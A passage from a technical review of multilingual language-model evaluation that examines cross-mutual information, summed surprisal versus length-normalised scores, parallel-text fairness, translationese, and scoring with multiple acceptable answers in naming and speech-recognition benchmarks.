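| Average into English | 43.5 | 154.2 | 57.3 | 96.9 |

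(Some rows differ from the exact subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding.)

For Finnish, BLEU is higher when translating into English, but XMI is higher when translating out of it. The English source reduces the bits needed to predict a Finnish sentence by 98.0, while the Finnish source reduces the bits needed to predict an English sentence by 92.1. The averages follow the same pattern, with BLEU 4.8 points lower out of English than into it and XMI 5.2 bits higher.

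Replacing BLEU with bits per sentence removes the apparent disadvantage of translating out of English, even before any subtraction. With the source available, an average sentence takes 57.5 bits out of English and 57.3 bits into it, which is practically no difference. Predicting the Finnish translation even takes slightly fewer bits than predicting the English one. Subtracting then gives translation out of English an advantage. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the language models, which need 5.4 more bits for an average sentence in the other languages than for an English one.

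Whether this makes translation out of English easier depends on what "easier" means. The source removes more uncertainty in that direction, but there was more to remove. It removes 64.0% of the bits needed without it when translating out of English, and 62.8% when translating into English. The two directions are equally hard if difficulty means the uncertainty that remains.

Bugliarello and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that the difficulty of modelling Finnish, with its many inflections, held back the system that translated into it. The Finnish language model needed 158.6 bits per sentence, slightly less than the Spanish one, yet BLEU was 20 points lower for translation into Finnish than into Spanish. Part of that gap is real, since translations into Finnish needed 9 bits more than translations into Spanish even with the source. The rest may come from the way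 BLEU counts words. Greek fits their argument better, because it has a higher XMI than Spanish but a lower BLEU score, and its sentences take more bits to predict without the source.

### Checking XMI against BLEU

When the target language stays the same, BLEU is a reasonable guide to which source languages are harder. Its correlation with XMI, calculated from the published scores, is 0.96 for the 20 systems that translate into English. Bugliarello and colleagues take this close agreement between BLEU and XMI as confirmation that XMI works. But all 20 systems share one English language model, so the subtraction starts from 154.2 bits each time and can't change the ranking. The agreement therefore supports the use of cross-entropy but doesn't test the subtraction. For systems that translate out of English, where the subtraction matters, the correlation is 0.64. It would be lower if BLEU were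 unreliable across target languages, but also if XMI were.

The researchers next looked for properties of the languages that predict XMI. For the systems translating out of English, the correlation between XMI and inflection in the target language was −0.13, far from significant. BLEU scores in earlier work by Belinkov and colleagues (2017) had suggested that translating into richly inflected languages is harder. With 20 languages, though, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant even without correction for multiple tests, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

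The clearest predictor was the lexical variety of the source text, measured as the number of distinct word forms divided by the total number of words. Its correlation with XMI across all 40 systems was −0.52, so sources with more varied vocabulary tended to save fewer bits. The correlation remained statistically significant after correction for testing many features.

This correlation is weaker than it looks, however, because half of the systems translate from English and so share a single value for lexical variety. That value is presumably low, since English has few inflections, and these systems also have the higher average XMI. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect the difference in XMI between the two directions, which came mostly from the language models. Among the 20 systems translating into English, the correlation was −0.47 (p = 0.03) and was not significant after the correction.

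### Errors that do not cancel

Each cross-entropy is the entropy of the data plus the shortfall of a model. If D_LM and D_MT are the shortfalls of the language model and the translation model, then

H_LM(T) = H(T) + D_LM

H_MT(T|S) = H(T|S) + D_MT

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

XMI(S→T) = I(S;T) + D_LM − D_MT

XMI equals the true mutual information if both models are perfect or fall short by the same amount. A weak translation model lowers XMI, as it should, but a weak language model raises it. Suppose the true mutual information is 100 bits and the translation model falls short by 10 bits. XMI is then 90 bits with a perfect language model and 105 bits with one that falls short by 15 bits, although the translations are no better.

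Mutual information is symmetric. A Finnish sentence reveals exactly as much about its English translation as the English sentence reveals about the Finnish one:

H(T) − H(T|S) = H(S) − H(S|T)

Because the languages' mutual information is the same in both directions, the difference of 5.9 bits per sentence between translating into and out of Finnish must come from the shortfalls of the four models involved. If the two translation models fall equally short, the Finnish language model must fall short by 5.9 bits more than the English one. If the two language models fall equally short, the translation model into Finnish must fall short by 5.9 bits less than the one out of it. The figures fit both cases, but only the second would justify the claim that these systems translate into Finnish more easily. Bugliarello and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and describe XMI as a measure that "mostly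 highlights models' shortcomings".

Training stronger language models on each side would help show where the difference between directions comes from. If it shrank as the models improved, it came from the models.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, examined the same kind of subtraction statistically. A cross-entropy can only overestimate an entropy, but the difference between two overestimates may be too high or too low. They also proved that, without assumptions about the data, a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information from N samples can hardly exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. For all 193,733 sentence pairs in the Europarl experiment, that limit is about 42 bits, less than half the size of the reported XMI values.

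They nevertheless recommend the subtraction because it works well in practice. On artificial data with a known mutual information of 106.3 natural units, it gave 104.2, while the best competing method gave 62.0. On English–German translation pairs, it gave 54.7 bits. After they shuffled the pairs so that the sentences no longer corresponded, the estimate fell to −2.6 bits, though the true value should be about zero. An error of that size doesn't matter for judging whether a translation is related to its source, but it matters more for a 5-bit difference between directions.

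The choice of text also affects XMI. On Europarl, Bugliarello and colleagues found 104.0 bits from English into German and 96.5 bits the other way, almost twice the figure of McAllester and Stratos, who used other models and a different collection. Knowing the source generally saves more bits when sentences are longer, so XMI is comparable only across test sets with matching content. A similar XMI also doesn't imply similar accuracy, since perfect models would have the same XMI on datasets A and B of the invented plural tests.

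XMI closely resembles usable information, which also subtracts the loss when predicting an output with the input from the loss without it. Usable information uses the best models in a chosen family, whereas XMI uses two particular trained models. The two measures are equal if both of those models are the best in the chosen family. Usable information can differ between directions too, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out. The symmetry of mutual information depends on the rule that the entropy of a pair equals the entropy of one part plus the conditional entropy of the other. According to *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), that rule does not generally hold when predictions come from a limited family of models.

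### From translation systems to language models

Later researchers matched the two models more closely. In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) measured how much a translation model uses the preceding sentences by subtracting its cross-entropy with this context from its cross-entropy without it. Differences in architecture, training or random seed between two separate models could have affected the result, so they trained one model to translate both with and without context and used it for both terms. On English–German, the first sentence of context helped most, and further sentences added little. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extends the measure to individual sentences and words.

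The same idea works for a large language model, which can predict text with or without a source sentence in its prompt. Al Ali and colleagues applied it to translation between 44 languages. One prompt contained five example translations and the source sentence. The other contained only the target-language side of the examples, which still indicated the language and subject matter. They subtracted the translation's log-probability under the second prompt from its log-probability under the first.

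For a fixed target language, the resulting measure agreed closely with chrF in some models. On one test set, the correlation was 0.96 for the base version of Gemma 3 but only 0.26 for the version trained to follow instructions. Al Ali and colleagues suspect that the latter had seen the test text in training, which would have distorted the probabilities it assigned to that text without the source. Across target languages, the measure showed less pronounced clusters than chrF, and Chinese no longer stood out in every model. They could not establish that the measure was fully independent of the target language.

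One dependence remains because they divide the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, which makes the same saving look smaller in a language that the tokenizer splits into more pieces. Bugliarello and colleagues avoided this by using the log-probabilities of whole sentences.

Researchers have also applied the correction to multiple-choice tests, where a model may favour an answer just because its wording is common. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) corrects for the probability that the model assigns to each answer without the question, but tunes the strength of the correction separately for each language and task to maximise accuracy on validation items. This may help a model choose better answers, but it also makes the scoring rule differ between languages.

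Calculating XMI requires the probability of a fixed reference translation, both with and without the source. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and Al Ali and colleagues used only such models. Outsiders generally can't calculate XMI for closed models, because their providers usually return generated text, sometimes with probabilities for its tokens, and these can't be used to score a reference translation the model did not write.

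The probability of a translation is also hard to compute exactly for models that reason in writing before they answer, even when their parameters are public. It depends on the reasoning that precedes the translation, so an exact figure would require averaging over every chain of reasoning the model might have produced. Al Ali and colleagues switched the reasoning off, so their results describe the models without it.

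## Whether translations of one text give a fair comparison

Cross-mutual information subtracts the difficulty of the output language. A simpler approach is to test models on translations of one text, as researchers have also done with Europarl and the Bible. If every version has the same content, a difference in surprisal can't come from the choice of topic, so it should come from the models or the languages.

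Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether translations of one text give a fair comparison. In January, Poelman and de Lhoneux argued in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* that sentences with equal meaning need not carry equal information, and that the ranking of two languages can depend on which translation the researcher picks. In August, Yang, Wilcox and Arnett replied in *Apples to Apples?* that the main problem is dividing surprisal by the number of tokens, characters or bytes, and recommended using summed surprisal instead. Their evidence on units is convincing, but it doesn't answer the objection that the choice of translation matters. The January experiment does, however, make that objection look stronger than it is.

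### Six scores from one set of probabilities

Nearly all the scores in this dispute start from the same total. For a sentence of n tokens, c characters and b bytes,

summed surprisal: S = −Σ log₂ q(token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = 2^(S/n)

bits per character = S/c

bits per byte = S/b

information parity = S for the English version / S for the other language's version

mean reciprocal rank = (1/n) Σ 1/rank

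Mean reciprocal rank uses only the order of the probabilities, not their size. A token's rank is its position when the vocabulary is sorted from the most to the least probable next token. If the tokens of a three-token sentence have ranks 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. A true token ranked first adds 1 to the sum whether the model gave it a probability of 0.9 or 0.02. Higher is better for mean reciprocal rank and information parity, and lower is better for the other four.

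In the earlier example, an English sentence and its translation each take 60 bits to encode. A second translation, added here, also takes 60 bits, and each language has its own model. The first translation is in language B, whose alphabet uses two bytes per letter, and the second is in language C, which has a script like Chinese. The lengths are invented.

| | English | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
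| Tokens | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Characters | 40 | 48 | 12 |
| Bytes | 40 | 90 | 36 |
| Summed surprisal | 60 bits | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Perplexity | 64 | 8 | 32 |
| Bits per character | 1.5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Bits per byte | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Information parity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three models predicted the sentence equally well, but English has the worst perplexity, and C has the worst bits per character and bits per byte because it needs so few characters. Language B scores best on all three measures only because its version of the sentence is long.

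Information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis introduced in 2024, avoids this because it compares totals. If a model needs 60 bits for the English version and 75 for the translation, the parity is 60/75, or 0.8. The measure's weakness is that the numerator depends on how well the model predicts English. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) studies models adapted to a single new language, which can lose some of their English. That loss would raise the parity without any improvement in the new language. The paper therefore takes the English figure from the same English model in every comparison. Its test text is BOUQuET, a set of aligned paragraphs in 275 languages.

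The formula only works with totals. Poelman and de Lhoneux define parity as a ratio of bits per character, dividing each language's bits by its own character count, so the result depends on the script again. Language C would score 1.5/5, or 0.3. When they trained models on United Nations documents, a ratio of this kind could be read as showing that Chinese is more than three times as hard to model as English, a reading they give as an example but don't endorse. In the invented table, the script alone produces a ratio of that size.

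Within one language, dividing by bytes or characters does no harm, because every model faces the same text. The conversion from perplexity is

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

and *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalent formula to compare models with different tokenizers on a fixed set of documents. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) shows what can go wrong without it. On Telugu text, a model trained only on Telugu had a perplexity of 42.34, and a joint model for four South Indian languages had 39.70, which looks better. In bits per byte, the Telugu model was ahead, at 0.373 against 0.409. The two sets of figures imply that an average token was 14.5 bytes long for the Telugu model and 13.0 for the joint one. The joint model had easier steps but more of them, and it needed about 10% more bits for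 the same text.

The review *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* also recommends character-, morpheme- and byte-level scores for comparing languages, though it acknowledges that scripts and byte premiums still distort them. Other researchers report several scores side by side. For example, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) gives surprisal, perplexity, bits per character and bits per English character. This is a sensible precaution, but all four scores come from the same probabilities, so any difference in how they rank two languages comes from how they account for text length.

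The distortion can reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues tested the original GPT-2, which was trained on English, on FLORES sentences in four languages. The last column of the table below converts their totals to bits.

| Language | Perplexity | Mean reciprocal rank | Summed surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 0.43 | 143 |
| Chinese | 32.83 | 0.36 | 401 |
| Russian | 9.45 | 0.51 | 359 |
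| Arabic | 12.22 | 0.44 | 362 |

GPT-2's best language is Russian by both perplexity and mean reciprocal rank. But it picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian (guessing would give 50%). The tokenizer explains this discrepancy. Its vocabulary contains few pieces of Cyrillic text, so it cuts a Russian sentence into about 110 tokens, compared with about 25 for the English version. Many of those tokens are single bytes, and a model can predict the second byte of a letter fairly well without knowing any Russian.

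### Fifty models with equal training content

GPT-2 is an extreme case. To measure the distortion among models trained on the language they were tested in, Yang and colleagues used the 50 small models that they had trained on equal content, mostly film and television subtitles. Five models, with vocabularies ranging from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens, covered each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish. They scored every model on FLORES and calculated rank correlations between the scores and text length.

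| Score | Measure of length | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 |
| Perplexity | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Tokens | 0.89 |
| Summed surprisal | Characters | −0.38 |
| Summed surprisal | Bytes | 0.14 |
| Summed surprisal | Tokens | −0.19 |

The first four correlations all mean that longer text gets a better score. Bits per byte is the total number of bits divided by the number of bytes, so if byte counts differ between languages much more than the totals do, the byte counts will determine the ranking. Chinese, which needs few characters and few bytes, came last on both scores that divide by these counts.

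Perplexity and mean reciprocal rank depended mostly on vocabulary size. Models with small vocabularies scored better in every language, so a developer could raise a language's rank just by giving its model a smaller vocabulary. A small vocabulary splits the text into more tokens, which lowers perplexity, and leaves fewer wrong tokens that could rank above the right one. Six larger models, each trained on about 400 million words of Arabic, Chinese or English, showed the same pattern.

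None of the three correlations for summed surprisal was statistically significant, but ten languages are too few to establish much. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.38 with characters runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.3, so the data are compatible with no relation and with one as strong as that for bits per character. Yang and colleagues argue that the sample was large enough because it revealed the other scores' correlations, but those were so strong that almost any sample would have shown them. The 50 models used for the correlation with tokens don't help much, since they still cover only ten languages.

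The case for summed surprisal rests more on its formula, which doesn't divide by length and so can't reward a language for being split into many short pieces. The tokenizer can still affect the total by making the language harder or easier to learn, but that effect is a real property of the model and belongs in the score.

A score can be unrelated to length and still be useless, as a random number would be, so the score also has to be tested on a case where the right ranking is known independently. The 50 models don't provide such a case, because they all had the same training content and nobody knows which language they learned best. Yang and colleagues therefore used BLOOM, a multilingual model whose developers published the composition of its training data. The data was 31.3% English, 18.3% Chinese and less than 1% Arabic, with no Russian. If more training text leads to better prediction,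 BLOOM should do best in English, then Chinese, then Arabic, and worst in Russian.

Summed surprisal gave exactly this order for both sizes of BLOOM tested. Bits per byte and bits per character put Chinese last, although it had the second-most training data of the four languages. Perplexity put Russian first, for the same reason as with GPT-2. The researchers report the same pattern for other multilingual models, nine in total. For models without published training proportions, such as Llama and Qwen, they could only check whether the dominant language came first.

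A random ordering of four languages has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the expected one, so the result for BLOOM is unlikely to be luck. The result also shows how badly the other scores can fail. But the test was easy for summed surprisal, because the languages' shares of the training data differed enormously, from a third to less than a hundredth to none. It doesn't show that summed surprisal can rank two languages that a model has learned roughly equally well, which is the harder and more common problem.

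Yang and colleagues also repeated the comparison of the 50 models on 40,000 held-back sentences from the training collection and on 1,000 sentences from a parallel treebank, and found that the rankings by summed surprisal changed more between the three test sets than the other rankings did. They consider this a strength, since a ranking that mostly reflects scripts and vocabulary sizes will stay the same whatever the text. That is a fair point about the other scores, but a ranking by summed surprisal still describes the models' performance on one particular text, and researchers shouldn't extend it to the languages in general without trying others.

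### Equal meaning and equal information

The January objection applies to every score based on a model's probabilities, including summed surprisal. Shannon information depends only on how improbable a message is, and two sentences with the same meaning can have very different probabilities.

A little algebra shows what this does to a comparison. If every sentence has one definite meaning, its probability is the probability of that meaning times the probability of choosing this wording for it. Taking logarithms gives

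surprisal of the sentence = surprisal of the meaning + surprisal of the wording, given the meaning

Translators keep the meaning the same in every language, but the number of ways to express it can differ. Suppose one language has one way to express a message and another has four equally likely ways. Even a perfect model's loss would be 2 bits higher on each of the four than on the single wording. This difference comes from variety within an item, the variety that remains once the content is fixed, and parallel text doesn't remove it.

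Poelman and de Lhoneux tested how much wording matters with a set of 1,997 English news items. Each item had two independent German translations, plus a rewrite of each translation that paraphrased it as much as possible. They scored the texts with small English and German models trained on Europarl, and with one multilingual model trained on all 21 Europarl languages. They called an item consistent if its English score fell outside the range of its four German scores, because English then ranked the same way against every German version. If the English score fell inside that range, the item was inconsistent, and which language looked easier depended on the German version used. The shares of inconsistent items were as follows.

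| Score | Separate English and German models | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal per token | 47% | 51% |
| Bits per character | 50% | 52% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 50% | 51% |

If the English score and the four German scores were five random draws from the same distribution, the English one would be the highest or lowest for two items out of five, and the other 60% of items would be inconsistent. The observed 47% to 52% is therefore not far below what we would expect if the two languages were equally hard. The 60% baseline would fall to 33% with two German versions and rise to 82% with ten, so the observed percentages don't measure how unreliable the scores are in general. They do show that a single item is very weak evidence of which language a model predicts better.

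Researchers usually compare averages over a whole test set. In the four original sets, average German surprisal was between 6.43 and 6.64 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and English was 6.91, so German initially looked easier whichever set was used. Poelman and de Lhoneux then sorted the four versions of every item by score and made new sets, one with the easiest version of each item and one with the hardest.

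| German text | German, nats per token | English, nats per token | Language that looks easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four original sets | 6.43 to 6.64 | 6.91 | German |
| Easiest version of each item | 5.89 | 6.91 | German |
| Hardest version of each item | 7.23 | 6.91 | English |

All the German sets have the same meaning as the English text, so the last row still counts as parallel text. The pattern was the same for bits per character, mean reciprocal rank and the multilingual model. Poelman and de Lhoneux conclude that comparing languages with these scores requires strong assumptions, and that the scores may be unsuitable for deciding which language is easier to model.

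### How much of the reversal would happen by accident

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. One is that it measures surprisal per token, which has all the faults of perplexity and can fall when a change of wording raises the total surprisal. Suppose a German sentence has 10 tokens and a total surprisal of 60 bits, or 6 bits per token. A wordier version adds five predictable tokens at 2 bits each. The total rises to 70 bits, but the average falls to about 4.7, so the wordier version counts as easier. Sorting the versions by this score therefore partly sorts them by length.

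Yang and colleagues repeated the test with summed surprisal on the two ordinary translations and on two sets made by taking the lower- or higher-scoring translation of each item. English still had the lower total in all four comparisons. German consistently did better in bits per byte and bits per character. With perplexity, the order of the two languages could change with the translation, mostly in models with larger vocabularies. The January and August papers thus reach opposite conclusions about English and German on largely the same news text. The choice of unit is enough to explain the difference, though part of it may come from the training data, since one paper's models were trained on parliamentary speeches and the other's mainly on subtitles.

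The selection also matters because sorting the versions by score means choosing test items by their results, which no one does when building a benchmark. This affected only German. English had a single version of each item, so it stayed at 6.91, while the German average could move up or down. If English had also had four versions, the hardest German set would have had an equally extreme English counterpart.

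By a rough calculation, picking translations at random would have a much smaller effect. The easiest and hardest sets are 1.34 nats apart. If the scores of the four versions are normally distributed, a range of that size implies a standard deviation of about 0.65 nats. Choosing one version at random for each of the 1,997 items would then shift the German average by only about 0.015 nats (0.65 divided by the square root of 1,997). English is about 0.35 nats from the German average, so with this many items it is practically impossible for random choice to reverse the order of the two languages.

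In a short test it is quite possible. Yang and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes from the English–German data, 15 times for each size. With 1 to 100 sentences the rankings were unstable, and at about 500 they settled. Researchers shouldn't treat 500 as a general threshold, however, since the number depends on the size of the gap. A gap is clear when it exceeds about two standard errors, so

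sentences needed ≈ 4 × (standard deviation of the difference per sentence / average gap)²

If the difference between two languages' totals varies by 40 bits from sentence to sentence and averages 5 bits, about 256 sentences are enough to detect it. If it averages 2.5 bits, the test needs 1,024. With the same variation, the 2,009 sentences in FLORES are enough to detect an average difference of about 1.8 bits. Many pairs of languages in a large comparison will be closer than that, so their order will partly depend on chance.

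### Translations and paraphrases

Averaging only removes differences that vary at random from sentence to sentence. A translator who habitually explains more than the original says, or who prefers long words, shifts every sentence in the same direction, and a longer test does not remove that shift. The 11 German Bibles in the 2019 study by Mielke and colleagues differed by about 5% in bits, although each contained thousands of verses. Bible translators may well differ in style more than news translators do, but it would still be unwise to attribute a gap of a few per cent between two languages to the languages or the models when each has only one translation.

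Yang and colleagues object to the paraphrases on other grounds, arguing that people who paraphrase change the information along with the wording. Their example is a pair of English questions that Poelman and colleagues had used in 2025, *Do you know how to play chess?* and *Can you play chess?* The first is about whether someone knows the rules. The second can also be about whether a board is available or whether playing would be polite. If the two questions differ in meaning, there is no reason to expect equal surprisal, so a difference in surprisal doesn't count against the score. Translators have less room to change the information because they have to stay close to a source sentence.

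This is persuasive for deliberate paraphrases such as those in the German data, whose writers had changed as much as they could, but it is too broad as a general defence. Translators also have to choose between near-equivalents, and a German translator of the second chess question must decide which sense is meant. If small differences in meaning explain unequal surprisal between paraphrases, they also weaken the claim that translations hold meaning constant. Yang and colleagues admit that translations of the same source can also contain different amounts of information, and that adding the paraphrases could have put the lowest-scoring German set below English.

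Summed surprisal for all four German versions, in both randomly drawn and sorted sets, would settle this part of the dispute, but neither paper reports it. If English stayed ahead in random draws that included the paraphrases, the January result would be mostly due to the unit and the sorting. German is also the only language in either experiment with several versions of the same text. English and German are closely related, and translators may have more freedom when the target language's structure is very different from the source language's.

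### Test sentences that began in English

Parallel tests usually consist of an original text and many translations. FLORES began as English text, so only the English model is tested on original writing. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) summarises earlier findings that translations tend to have simpler words and sentences than original writing. They are also more explicit and more conventional, and they carry traces of the source language that simple classifiers can detect. Translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones.

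In her own experiment, Kunz trained small English models on web text machine-translated into English from 24 languages and tested them on ordinary English web pages. All the models had the same tokenizer and test text, so their perplexities are comparable. With a gigabyte of training text, a model trained on native English had a perplexity of 15.25, while the best model trained on translations, which were from Swedish, had 20.96. The translated text was also less varied. In 100 megabytes, native English had about 836,000 distinct word forms, compared with 351,000 in translations from Kinyarwanda and 611,000 in those from Javanese, the most for any source language.

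These numbers probably overstate the problem for FLORES, which used professional translators. The native English training text also came from the same collection as the test pages, as Kunz points out, and web pages in different languages cover different subjects. Still, the numbers show that translation can leave English text noticeably different from native English, in ways that depend on the source.

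Translation could bias a comparison in either direction. Simpler wording should lower a translation's total surprisal, while unnatural phrasing and the extra words used for explanation raise it. The effect also depends heavily on the model's training data. On Europarl, the difference between native and translated text disappeared once Mielke and colleagues balanced the training data. For languages with little text online, a large share of web text is machine-translated, so a model may predict translated test sentences better than sentences written by native speakers. Its score would then overstate how well it handles the language as people use it. Using originals in several languages, each translated into all the others, would spread this effect more evenly.

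### What equal content leaves open

Parallel text keeps the topic and facts the same across languages, so no language gets harder documents. Combined with summed surprisal, it also removes the effect of text length on the score. Parallel text doesn't equalise how many ways each language has of saying the same thing, how the translators worked, or how much of each language a model saw in training.

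Yang and colleagues accept that summed surprisal may reflect a language's information density as well as how well the model learned it, and that their proposal implicitly assumes languages encode roughly comparable amounts of information. Linguists dispute that assumption in the debate over equal complexity. Yang and colleagues reply that any remaining bias is less arbitrary because it comes from the languages themselves and not from engineering choices. That is true if one wants to know how many bits a message takes in each language. It helps less in judging whether a developer has served one language's speakers worse than another's, because that comparison needs to remove the entropy of the language.

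Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of a message would in principle remove the part of the surprisal that comes from the choice of wording, but a few reference translations are far too few. If four versions have surprisals of 60, 62, 64 and 66 bits, their combined probability corresponds to 59.6 bits, hardly less than the best version alone, because the sum omits the many wordings that nobody wrote down. Poelman and de Lhoneux mention an alternative, a database of close translations with detailed marking of grammar and meaning, which Sproat and colleagues proposed in 2014 to quantify how much information each language expresses. The database was apparently never completed.

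A multilingual model has extra surprisal at the start of a sentence because it must spread its probability over many languages. If it gives a language a probability of 1 in 1,000, this adds about 10 bits to the first words, which a model trained only on that language avoids. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by scoring only the second half of each FLORES sentence, given the first half. Its small single-language models, with at most 125 million parameters, had lower summed surprisal on 98 of 204 languages than all four larger models or model versions they were compared with. Scoring half a sentence is fair for comparing two models in one language, but between languages it partly undoes the matching of content, since the second half of a Turkish sentence normally contains the verb and the second half of its English translation often doesn't.

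A lower total also doesn't guarantee a better benchmark score. Chang and colleagues tested their models on Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark with four answer choices per question. The models averaged 28.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet they averaged 78.8% on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, more than any of the multilingual models in that comparison. Predicting a language's sentences well and answering questions in it are different abilities, at least in models this small.

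## Tasks with more than one correct output

Most benchmarks score the answer a model writes, not the probability it gives to a reference answer. If the answer key lists only one of several acceptable answers, a model loses more points in languages and datasets that allow more variety in wording, spelling or inflection.

Suppose a model always gives an acceptable answer in two languages, P and Q. Every answer has two acceptable forms in P and five in Q, all equally common, and the answer key lists only the form its writer used. The model can expect to match the key on 50% of items in P and 20% in Q, a 30-point gap in scores even though it makes no mistakes. Always using the same form wouldn't raise its expected scores, because the key's form varies at random from item to item. The residual entropy is 1 bit in P and 2.32 bits in Q.

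### Estimating variety from human answers

Asking several people to respond to the same item helps show how many answers are acceptable, which a single recorded answer can't. *The Multilingual Picture Database* (Duñabeitia, Baciero and colleagues, 2022) reports the names that speakers of 32 languages or language varieties typed for the same 500 drawings. For each drawing in each language, it also gives the entropy of the names in bits, which measures how much they varied. The average of this entropy over all drawings estimates a language's residual entropy, with the drawing as the input.

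The average was lowest in Spanish, at 0.30 bits, and highest in Mandarin, at 1.07. The most common name made up 93% of the valid answers in Spanish and 73.3% in Mandarin. If the answer key listed only that name, a model that named each drawing as a randomly chosen speaker would score about 20 points lower in Mandarin than in Spanish. A model that always gave the most common name would score 100% in both languages, so the gap also depends on how the model chooses among valid answers.

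Part of this difference comes from how the drawings were selected. Duñabeitia and colleagues chose the 500 drawings from a set of 750 because speakers of six European languages, including Spanish, agreed on their names. Mandarin speakers were not included in the selection. The choice of pictures also matters within one language. *Timed picture naming norms for 800 photographs of 200 objects in English* reports 1.38 bits for its photographs and 0.66 for an earlier set of line drawings, a difference almost as large as the one between Spanish and Mandarin.

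Few benchmarks have as many answers per item as these picture studies, and small samples underestimate entropy because they miss rare answers. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the usual approximation for n people and K effective answers:

average estimate ≈ true entropy − (K − 1) / (2n ln 2)

The error grows with K, so it is larger in the more varied language. With three people per item, the estimates for P and Q would average 0.69 and 1.20 bits, a difference of 0.51 bits instead of the true 1.32. Estimates of the accuracy ceiling have the same problem. The simplest one, the average share of people who give the most common answer to an item, would be 75% in P and 52% in Q, although the true ceilings are 50% and 20%.

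Inoshita tried several corrections on GoEmotions, a collection of texts, each labelled with emotions by about 3.4 people on average. With seven categories, the lowest achievable error rate ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the estimator. Some disagreement comes from careless labelling, and allowing for this lowered the 25.8% figure to 19.7%. In a comparison between languages, less careful annotators could therefore make one language's answers look more ambiguous than they are.

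Translations and other long answers need a different approach, because people rarely produce exactly the same text twice. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, measured how much the references for one sentence differ:

u = average edit distance between two references / average length of a reference

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. By this measure, English–German translation allowed much more variety than correcting the grammar of English sentences, and longer sentences allowed more than short ones. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, compared pairs of human answers in a similar way and found little variety in translation and text simplification but a great deal in dialogue. The single-reference penalty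 should therefore be largest in open-ended tasks. However, these distances are not entropies. Edit distance also depends on how the text is divided into units, so comparing it between languages brings back the problems of tokens and characters.

### Accepting several answers

An obvious remedy is to collect several references and accept a match with any of them. If r people independently supply one each, and there are k equally common forms, the expected score of a model that always answers acceptably is

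1 − (1 − 1/k)^r

| References per item | Language P | Language Q | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 2 | 75% | 36% | 39 points |
| 4 | 94% | 59% | 35 points |
| 10 | 99.9% | 89% | 11 points |

Adding a second reference makes both scores fairer but widens the gap between them, because two references cover a larger share of P's acceptable forms than of Q's. Adding only a few references can therefore make a comparison between languages worse. Listing every acceptable form avoids this problem, and speech-recognition researchers have begun to do so.

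A recording can have more than one correct transcript because many languages have no fixed spelling. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) gives examples from Arabic and Italian dialects and from language varieties across Africa, Asia, Oceania and the Americas. Transcripts are usually scored by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. In *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017), four people transcribed the same dialectal Arabic recordings and disagreed on about 13% of the words. The baseline system's error rate averaged 63.2% against a single transcript and was 58.0% when a match with any of the four counted as correct.

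Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, compiled acceptable spelling variants for 22 languages. A language model generated spellings for every word or phrase in the reference transcripts, including other ways to write loanwords, numbers and compounds. Native speakers then removed wrong variants and added missing ones. The error rates below are for one recognition model, Canary.

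| Language | One spelling accepted | Variants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Gujarati | 14.6% | 9.7% |
| Tamil | 27.0% | 17.2% |
| Malayalam | 30.1% | 16.0% |

The gap between Malayalam and Marathi fell from 18.4 points to 7.9, so spelling accounted for more than half of it. The number of variants would not have predicted this, since the published totals work out at about 1.8 variants per word in Malayalam and 2.4 in Marathi. Some of the Marathi variants are probably rare, and a rarely used spelling adds little residual entropy.

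The list of variants is incomplete. Error rates fell by another 6.9 points on average when the researchers used the model's output, corrected by transcribers, as the reference. Bhogale and colleagues attribute this to unclear audio that allows several readings. The drop may also reflect leniency, since people correcting a text tend to leave anything plausible unchanged.

Large differences remain even when a benchmark accepts variants. *Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems in the same 22 languages and accepted an average of 1.5 forms per word. On the clearer Manipuri recordings, IndicConformer had an error rate of 10.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 51.8%, a difference that must come from the models. In *Voice of India* (2026), which also accepts variants, the best model had error rates of 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili.

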